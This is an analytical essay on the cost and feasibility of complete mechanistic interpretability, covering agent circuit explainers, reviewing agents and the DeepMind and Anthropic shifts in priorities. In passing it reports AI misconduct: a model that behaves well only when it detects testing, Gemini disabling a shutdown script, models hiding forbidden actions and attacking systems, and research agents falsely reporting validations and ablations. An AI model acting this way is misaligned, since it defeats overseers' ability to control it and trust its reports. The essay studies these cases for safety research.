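Testing a mechanism thoroughly takes time at every stage. Someone has to choose the parts, run interventions, read the results, form a hypothesis and test it. A tool that makes one stage easy may leave the rest as laborious as before. Researchers seldom report how much time the work takes. Most of the figures they do give are mentioned only in passing, and they measure different things.

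### What each stage costs

Choosing the parts takes almost no effort if the parts are neurons. Learned features require training a second network, which can be bigger than the first. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents needs 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.1 billion. Autoencoders for all 32 layers would have 34 billion weights in total, more than four times as many as Llama. Training them would still take much less compute than training Llama did, because they need far fewer tokens.

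Single interventions also take little compute, since most need only a run or two of the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that explains the attention heads and MLP layers of published circuits. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per head or layer, such as patching an activation or looking up what a head attends to.

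Reading the results takes people much longer. An experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse one prompt's attribution graph, according to a Neuronpedia podcast quoted in an undated LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. The figure dates from 2025 or later, since Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025. The post's author spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so at two hours a prompt, each success would take about eight hours.

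According to Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025), fully understanding a circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse models takes about a day. Such a circuit has perhaps half a dozen neurons and attention channels. By comparison, GPT-2's circuit for names has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the MLP layers. Understanding a circuit in a day therefore depends on first training the model to be simple, which takes 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation.

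The best estimate of how long checking takes comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). Experts took an average of 2.2 hours to review a finished interpretability project, including rerunning its code and trying its findings on new cases.

### The price of interactions

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (June 2026) reported what they paid for commercial language models to explain parts of small circuits, which works out at between 21 and 91 cents per part. The following calculation is only an illustration, and assumes that explaining each neuron and each interaction between neurons costs 50 cents.

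According to its published configuration, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. In a single run of the model, a neuron can only affect neurons in later layers, either at the same token or, through attention, at later tokens. A pair therefore has to come from two different layers:

neurons = 32 × 14,336 = 458,752

pairs = 14,336² × (32 × 31 / 2) ≈ 102 billion

| What needs explaining | Number | Cost at 50 cents each |
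|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 458,752 | $229,000 |
| Pairs in different layers | 102 billion | $51 billion |
| Groups of three in different layers | 15 quadrillion | $7 quadrillion |

There is little reason to pay for all the pairs, because the neurons in most of them hardly interact. But even if only one pair in 1,000 matters, there are still about 222 pairs for every neuron, and they would cost $51 million in total.

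At a single token, the strength of each direct connection between two neurons depends on the dot products of one neuron's output vector with the other's two input vectors, and a single modern AI chip could calculate all of these dot products within a minute. The expensive part is working out what the connections do, which depends on what else is active at the time. This is a good reason to study one behaviour at a time. The circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement has at most 19,900 pairs, which would cost about $10,000 at the same rate.

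Ablating attention heads one at a time can miss effects that appear when they are ablated together. Khan and colleagues studied how Llama-3-8B completes sums such as "A+B+C=", using 99 sums that it gets right. Three attention heads carry information about C to the final token. Ablating only the first head cuts accuracy from 100% to 75%, ablating only the second cuts it to 98%, and ablating only the third has no effect. But when the first head is already ablated, ablating the second cuts accuracy from 75% to 41%, and then ablating the third cuts it to 12%.

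Someone who tested these heads one at a time would have dismissed the third. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The largest circuit that Haklay and colleagues used has 64 heads, which form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three.

### Size and precision

Some of the effort of explaining a model grows with its size, even if the standard of explanation stays the same. Each run takes more computation, sparse autoencoders have to be larger, and there are more parts to describe. Llama-3.1-405B has 6.7 million neurons, about 15 times as many as the 8B model, and about 220 times as many pairs of neurons.

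Making an explanation precise can also take a lot of effort, even for a tiny network, as ARC found with its 432-parameter model. Haklay and colleagues give an example from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Earlier researchers had described one of its attention heads as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label may be good enough for a rough account of how the model completes sentences about two people, but a precise account also has to cover what the head does the other 58% of the time, which may not have a short description.

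More precise claims also take more data to check. Halving the uncertainty in a measured accuracy takes about four times as many examples. Explanations with more parts need even more data, because the description of each part usually has to be more accurate for the whole to be equally good.

### Starting again with each new model

Retraining a network from a different random start gives it different weights. Neuron 500 in the new network has no particular relation to neuron 500 in the old one, so a catalogue of what each neuron does is hard to reuse. The new network might still learn the same algorithm, but the evidence on this is mixed.

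Even networks that learn the same simple task can use different algorithms. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, summarises work on modular addition in which some networks used the familiar "Clock" method of adding angles, and others used a "Pizza" method or something more complicated. The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the clock face. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 and the midpoint of 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3, so a network can identify pairs with the same sum by the line their midpoints fall on. An explanation of a Clock network would be wrong about a Pizza network, although both give the same answers.

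Circuits differ between language models too. In the published analyses that Haklay and colleagues collected, the circuit for names has 18 heads in six groups in GPT-2 small and 14 heads in seven groups in Pythia-160M. Some of this difference may arise because different teams did the two analyses.

Explaining one network sometimes helps explain another. Gross and colleagues interpreted one network that finds the largest of four numbers, and the other 150 turned out to work the same way. Arora and colleagues found the step from Dallas to Texas in Llama after Anthropic had found it in Claude. In both cases the earlier work saved time by supplying a hypothesis, but the researchers still had to find and test the parts in the new network.

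Gao hopes the savings will grow. If researchers fully understood a model like GPT-1, they might find recurring patterns that would make GPT-2 easier to understand. This is plausible, but an interpretable GPT-1 was still a goal when Gao wrote the essay.

### Agents as circuit explainers

Interpretability is an attractive use of AI agents because the experiments run entirely on computers and agents can test many of the claims by intervening on a model. Agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, as in Tigges and colleagues' study. By 2026, several groups had also tried agents on circuits.

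Khan and colleagues built the clearest test, using 84 small transformers whose mechanisms are known because researchers trained them to follow chosen programs for simple tasks such as counting or sorting. Their agent, HyVE, receives five examples of the task and a list of the parts in the circuit. For each part, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code for an intervention that tests the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposed role, it proposes another, up to three in all. Finally, it gives each part one of five role labels and says what task the whole circuit performs.

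| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Correct tasks | Code that ran | Quality of test plans (0–2) | Cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | $0.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | Self-hosted |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 163 parts, 72 are labeled "mapper", so an agent that always gave this answer would score 44%. The circuits are also tiny, averaging about two parts each. Still, identifying 83% of the tasks for 40 cents each is useful.

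The agents were good at forming hypotheses that fitted what they had seen, but worse at testing them. For example, one network calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. An agent said that a certain head attends mainly to the x's, but it attends equally to all earlier tokens. One proposed test was to ablate the head and see whether the output changed. That would show whether the head matters, but not which tokens it attends to.

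Even more worryingly, an agent can score well without doing the tests. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it guessed from the examples without loading the network.

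The agents also ranked differently when they explained an ordinary language model. In Llama-3-8B, a circuit of ten parts adds three numbers. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions of these parts correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had done best at identifying tasks, got one right and seven wrong. It often assumed that a part mattered because its output pointed towards the correct answer. The last MLP layer's output does point that way, but ablating the layer reduces accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

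Other systems save time on reading graphs. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) describes a language model that groups the latents or neurons in a graph using their written descriptions, which people usually do by hand. On prompts like the Dallas one, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. This could save much of the two hours, but it can't correct a graph that misrepresents the model. The test also used prompts where researchers already expected an intermediate step.

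### Reproducing published work

Haklay and colleagues found several problems with testing an agent on circuits that people have already explained. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 six published circuits, each with 8 to 64 attention heads. The agent studied every part separately and then grouped the parts by function. Its answers often agreed with the published ones, though not perfectly.

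A simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one go, with no further experiments. The agent's own experiments were often sensible, such as testing whether a head still worked when "talked to" replaced "gave". But comparing final answers doesn't measure the quality of these experiments, so it can't show whether they made the explanation more trustworthy.

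Claude had also seen the answers. When asked about the circuit for names, it could list the heads and their roles from memory. To test how much this memory helped, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. The explanations got much worse once more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude was using the evidence. Below that level the explanations changed little, either because Claude could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it remembered the answer.

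The published answers can be wrong too, as with the "previous-token" head. Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. A grouping scores well if swaps within groups change the output less than swaps between groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averages were between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent found some real structure, but even the human groupings were not very distinct. The test also doesn't check whether a group's description is correct.

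### Agents that review research

Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, which includes Bai, has worked on using agents to check interpretability research. In a talk about this work, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan argued that the bottleneck in 2025 was reviewing and trusting agents' results, and no longer getting agents to run experiments. In one of his examples, an agent claimed to have validated a circuit, but its code only checked whether each part was on the agent's own list of parts. Other agents reported ablation studies that did not appear in their code.

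The group's reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's report, inspects and reruns the code, and fills in a checklist. It also tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 projects. Ten were agents' attempts to replicate published work, ten were agents' answers to open-ended questions, and the other ten were by people.

The reviewing agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found and reported 51 more that they had missed. Without permission to run code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%. In one project, the researching agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's, but a rerun gave 0.72. The researching agent had used only some of the examples. Since the rerun's correlation was higher, a reader checking only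 whether the circuit worked might not have noticed the problem.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but some failures were coding errors that an agent made early on and then fixed. The agreement figures also call for some caution, because the three experts helped write the paper and only one of them reviewed each project. The researchers ran the reviewing agent three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, which makes missed problems less likely and false alarms more likely.

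The experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, so most of the extra problems are probably real. But the agent missed 20 failures that a person caught, and a missed failure matters more than a false alarm if nobody else checks. Tan said in the talk that the group did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

### Choosing what to study

Agents do very well at research when a computer can score the result. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, described in an undated post, tried to train a model without correct labels to perform as well as one trained with them. A method tuned by people had closed 23% of the performance gap. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise used agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public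 benchmarks can measure.

The same is true of designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight machine learning problems. Participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a given score with 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that choosing problems with quick feedback and easily verified results may overstate how far research can be automated.

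When there is no score to aim at, models do much worse. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even the best model may not have done better than chance.

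This evidence is about agreement with experts' preferences, and the experts could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing the ideas themselves by comparing more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers that researchers later published. The models found the general directions a field would take but rarely the concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts judged the proposals that resembled no human paper to be the worst, which suggests that these were mostly weak ideas rather than overlooked good ones. Neither benchmark is specifically about interpretability, where judging proposals might be easier or harder.

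### From producing to checking

Agents have made candidate explanations very cheap, so for now the bottleneck has mostly moved from producing explanations to checking them. HyVE explained a small circuit for at most $1.76, while a person took 2.2 hours to review a project. A project contains much more than one small circuit, but an hour of an expert's time costs far more than $1.76, so even a quick human check would usually cost more than the explanation.

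Agents could supply more of the effort if interpretability had a measure on which a wrong explanation couldn't score well. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of, so the field has to use weaker ones. When every attempt scores zero, agents can't tell whether one is better than another. Having them optimise the weaker measures is also risky, because people have already found maps that pass interchange tests for mechanisms the model doesn't have, and an agent searching for a high score could find many more.

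Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates are more promising in this respect. A computer can check a proof's guarantee, whoever wrote it, and can compare an estimate with the network's measured accuracy. But someone still has to check that the estimate comes from the weights and not from disguised sampling. The Alignment Research Center regards matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network as a lesser achievement than fully understanding it, so even an agent that met the challenge might leave much of the network unexplained.

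## Why do few researchers attempt complete explanations, and are they right?

The 432-parameter challenge has been open since January 2026, and there is little sign that more than a couple of people have worked on it. The field has plenty of researchers. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said when introducing a 2025 interview with Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years.

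Complete explanation used to be a common long-term goal, but far fewer people have tried to completely explain any particular network, however small. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks as the historical focus of Anthropic's team, one of the best known in the field. The attempts on networks trained for bracket matching, modular addition, group operations and finding the largest number came from a few small teams. Even the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is "less focused" on full understanding than on the easier goal of matching random sampling.

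So attempts at completeness were rare even while the goal was popular, and the laboratories' recent changes of direction can't be the only reason.

### Strict tests and unimpressive papers

ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It suggests that one likely reason is confusion over what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean.

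Confusion about what counts as a complete explanation is a plausible reason that few researchers attempt one. Someone who has explained five neurons out of 16 has no agreed way to say how much is left. Nobody expects an explanation of a language model to be complete, so the question hardly comes up there. But confusion can't be the whole cause, because ARC's challenge has a precise target and still few researchers have attempted it.

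In the opinion essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that publishing incentives discourage attempts at complete explanations. He says every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so progress means moving to a somewhat stricter test than last time, and the new result looks no more impressive than the previous one.

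A new circuit that recovers 60% of a behaviour under a harsh ablation may be a far better explanation than an earlier one that recovered 90% under a much more lenient ablation, but its score looks worse in an abstract. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour. The essay includes no figures on what reviewers reward, so the suggestion that rigour gets too little credit is an insider's impression, though a believable one.

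*The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes a different pressure. Researchers who study a model's internals need extra tools, and reviewers then compare their results with those of methods that never look inside the model. This favors work that beats those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders fits this description, since simple probes did better than the autoencoders at detecting harmful prompts.

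If an easily trained probe is enough for a task, people should use it. The objection to judging research by performance on tasks is stronger when the goal is to understand something. Nanda and colleagues argue in DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a task can measure understanding too. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. A good score requires some insight into the model, but a team that finds the goal gets the top score whether or not it explains the rest of the network.

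### Late returns

The benefits of gears-level understanding also tend to come late. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued this about gears-level models in general in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019). If you have one maze to solve, you may as well use trial and error. Studying how mazes are built takes longer, and is worthwhile only if you have many more to solve.

Suppose a company spends 100 days working out how its neural network operates, and can then trace and fix each unwanted behaviour in one day instead of five. Both approaches take 125 days for 25 behaviours, so understanding the network first saves time only if there are more than 25 to fix.

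Now suppose the company replaces the model after only 15 behaviours. Understanding it has cost 100 + 15 = 115 days, compared with 75 for doing without. What happens next depends on how much of the understanding carries over to the new model:

| Share that carries over | First model | Each later model | Total for three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 days | 115 days | 345 days |
| 60% | 115 days | 55 days | 225 days |
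| No attempt to understand | 75 days | 75 days | 225 days |

If nothing carries over, the company loses 40 days on every model and should stop. If 60% carries over, it breaks even on the third model and saves 20 days on each one after that.

The real share is unknown. The 151 networks trained to find the largest of four numbers all worked the same way, but networks that learn modular addition can use different methods. Gao expects the most valuable knowledge to outlast current models, and gives this as a main reason for the work. Someone could accept all of Gao's reasoning and still choose other work if they expect the most important models to arrive before this research produces useful results.

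An individual researcher also has less to gain than the field does, because the researcher spends the 100 days while the savings may go to other people working on later models. Grants and publications reward results within a year or two, so even work that benefits everyone may attract few researchers.

### Google DeepMind's turn

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced on 1 December 2025 that completely reverse-engineering networks was no longer its main goal. It now picks problems that seem important for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. For each problem, it looks for a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would show real progress, and then tries the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025) uses an example from Anthropic in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision.

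When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested, and it behaved well when it noticed. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that correlated with this awareness and subtracted it as the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of bad behaviour then rose to about 8%. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

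Nanda and colleagues conclude that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough. It was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, but it is much less clear whether 8% is the right figure. Several other steering directions also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Some directions may have removed only the talk about tests, and others may have damaged the model in a way that made it behave badly. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that side effects are a core difficulty. You would want a better account of the mechanism to tell these possibilities apart.

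Their second example needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems, and sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. This approach was quick and convincing, but it depended on being able to read the model's reasoning.

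The team says it changed direction partly because newer models have more interesting behaviour to study, such as deception and awareness of tests. Most interpretability methods work poorly on this behaviour because it can arise over long stretches of reasoning and many tool calls. The team was also disappointed by progress on ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and ablations gave unclear results because other parts of a model compensated. Training models to be interpretable from the start showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for the largest ones.

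The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the chance that AGI arrives in two to five years, since those are the cases it most wants to influence. But it would favour short feedback loops even if AGI were 20 years away because, it says, researchers without them fool themselves about how much progress they are making. It spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders and found afterwards that it had learned little from the scores about what the tool was good for.

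Nanda and colleagues call complete explanation one bet among several, and they don't claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. Their working rules do make it hard to pursue, though. The team aims to get a good signal on a new direction within two weeks, and it holds studies of toy models to a higher standard because the models' quirks may not generalise. Either rule would probably exclude a project to explain 432 weights. They also want ambitious work judged by how much it helps with practical tasks, which is reasonable for a method that is ready to use but harsh for one that may need years of work.

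### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a similar change. Over the previous year, its interpretability team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science, studying what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction. But the plan to break networks into interpretable components and describe how all of them interact is no longer its main focus.

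Much of Lindsey's case is that methods for looking inside models are increasingly needed. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, and this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The shutdown investigation at DeepMind might have been harder if the model had not written out its reasoning.

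The other demand is for investigations. Claude and other AI models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Someone then has to find out what the model was "thinking" and what in the situation led to its decision. Lindsey's team has recently put a lot of effort into such cases, including incidents in cybersecurity tests.

These are good reasons to move people in 2026, but they are weak evidence about whether complete explanations are feasible. A laboratory can move researchers to more urgent work without learning anything about whether their earlier work could succeed. The two laboratories' decisions also shouldn't count as independent judgments, because DeepMind's leading example came from Lindsey's team.

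### Renewed interest in neurons

The work on neurons in late 2026 partly took the opposite direction. Cammarata now thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than feared, because researchers can study networks directly. Cammarata wants researchers to do ordinary science on neurons and circuits, with AI agents running experiments at scale.

The idea has attracted interest outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, where Cammarata works, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

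Superposition, one of the obstacles on DeepMind's list, was supposed to make the parts of a network unreadable. If Cammarata is right, it is a less serious obstacle than that. Parts that compensate for one another, and behaviour that unfolds over hours of tool use, would still be just as hard to explain.

Some of the new work on neurons is pragmatic. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to study "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. A model's score on a test of that knowledge falls whether the training removes the knowledge or only hides it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide it. This result is useful, and it didn't require a full account of any model.

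Both sides of this debate could learn from a test that testingthewaters proposes. The test applies explanations based on neurons to unusual text, such as strings of random words, attempts to get round a model's safety training, or a made-up system whose next state the model has to predict from recent observations. An explanation passes if you learn more from it about what the model will do than you would from just reading the prompt.

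### Can anyone hold a complete explanation?

Some critics think the goal was a mistake from the start. In a comment on DeepMind's post, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the outcome entirely predictable and said the approach had dominated for so long because people deferred to a few admired researchers. Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that explaining large networks from the bottom up is unlikely to work because they are complex systems. They prefer to work from the top down, starting with the patterns of activity that accompany high-level properties such as honesty.

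A reply to Gao's essay gives a more careful version of the objection. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, then no human can fully understand one, because it absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind.

The person may only need to be able to answer any one question about the model, given plenty of time. But to be sure of the answer, they would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, and for that they would need all the detail again. A good argument that falls short of certainty might be enough. The commenter used to be hopeful about this, but is less so now because some attention heads take over from ablated ones and others push against the right answer. The commenter adds that anyone who settles for this standard might as well call the work pragmatic.

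Programmers can manage software too large for any of them to hold in mind because its sections have narrow connections between them. A programmer fixing the printing code can usually ignore the rest. The objection to Gao is therefore partly a claim about how networks are structured. If a trained network has few sections that connect narrowly to the rest, checking one part means checking nearly every part, and the densely connected neurons in ARC's network are a discouraging sign.

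The argument about human memory doesn't apply to small networks. The 432 numbers that make up one such network fit on a printed page, so researchers failed to explain it for some other reason, which presumably applies to larger networks too. An explanation also doesn't have to fit in a person's head if a computer can check it, as ARC's standard allows.

Another commenter, a mathematician, raises the possibility that a network might have a good explanation for each small region of its inputs, but no single explanation that covers them all. Each explanation could count as complete for its own region. To use them, you would need to know which region a new input belongs to, and safety researchers worry most about inputs that fall outside all of the regions.

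### What the extra understanding would be for

Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each attempt gives programmers a little information, from which they can build a wrong picture. With a debugger, they can stop the program and inspect everything, and they often find that several of their assumptions were false. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would do the same for questions that behaviour alone can't settle, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers.

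Such a debugger would help with questions like the uncertain 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gao's case rests on analogies with software. Nobody has a nearly complete explanation of a large model, so nobody has shown that one would settle a practical question that a partial explanation leaves open.

A reader of the essay also argues that any partial method becomes less useful when developers act on its results. Suppose a probe detects deception, and developers keep changing the model until the probe no longer detects any. They may have removed the deception, or they may have selected a model whose deception the probe can't detect. The more heavily they rely on the probe, the less they can learn from a negative result. A complete explanation would reveal any remaining deception and help developers fix its cause.

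This is the best argument for completeness, because it applies most strongly to the most dangerous models. But the explanation must stay complete while the model changes, and if every round of training meant another 100 days of work, developers would go back to the probe. One easier precaution is to use the probe to choose among finished models, which the same reader notes puts less pressure on it than training against it directly.

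Nobody yet knows how quickly partial methods fail when models are trained against them. Researchers could measure this by training current models against probes of varying quality and recording how soon each probe stops working.

### Science and marginal gains

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objects to the way DeepMind's team chooses its research. In a comment on the post, Ngo argues that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that hardly anyone could have said in advance what they would be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that paid off within ten years. Ngo fears that a generation of AI safety researchers has settled for small improvements and no longer tries to solve the main problem. (Ngo's sharpest criticism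 is of other parts of AI safety, and Ngo calls pragmatic interpretability "significantly more principled" than those.)

One commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely expect them to greatly reduce the risk from AI. Another pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI, and so helped to create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers wanted to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside in favour of scores that were easier to read.

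Newton and Darwin are not a fair sample, since nobody remembers the people whose curiosity led nowhere. DeepMind's own post provides better evidence for Ngo. It describes a project, supervised by Lindsey, that began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. After a month or two of trying things, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. They could then ask concrete questions, such as whether holding the model to this direction makes it harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues accept that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had needed a measurable task from the start.

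They still think most researchers should set themselves a time limit, because Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. That may be right for one project, but if everyone followed the advice, nobody would work on problems that take three years to show a result.

### Where the disagreement lies

Much of this argument is about questions that researchers could answer. They could find out how much of an explanation still applies to a newly trained network, and how long partial methods keep working when developers optimise against them. They could also find out whether a network of a few hundred weights has a short explanation that people have missed. A clear answer to any of these questions ought to change minds in both camps.

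When AGI will arrive is also a question of fact, but no experiment can settle it in time to plan around the answer. How to act under that uncertainty depends on priorities. DeepMind's team concentrates on cases where AGI arrives within two to five years because it thinks those matter most. Someone with the same forecast could reasonably put some effort into cases where there is more time. If AI agents will soon do most of the research, researchers have less reason to do slow work by hand now and more reason to prepare good problems and strict tests for the agents.

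The two sides make fairly similar recommendations. The commenter who calls full human understanding unattainable likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue, partly because they seem more likely to apply to future systems. Gao presents the work as a big bet on something that might not be possible. The two sides disagree mostly about how many people should work on these projects.

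Researchers are right not to attempt complete explanations of the largest models for now. Nobody can yet fully explain a network of 432 weights, and hundreds of people working on a model with billions would probably produce many more partial explanations. The urgent work that Lindsey describes also needs people with the same skills.

The neglect of small networks is much harder to defend. They take very little compute to run, the objection about human memory doesn't apply to them, and anyone can check the results. Moving ten people to this work from a field of hundreds would hardly slow the laboratories' safety work. ARC expects that people will need to find networks of a few hundred parameters easy before they can fully understand one with billions. If ten good researchers with AI agents spent two years on such networks and made no progress, their failure would be far better evidence against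 the ambitious programme than anything its critics have now.
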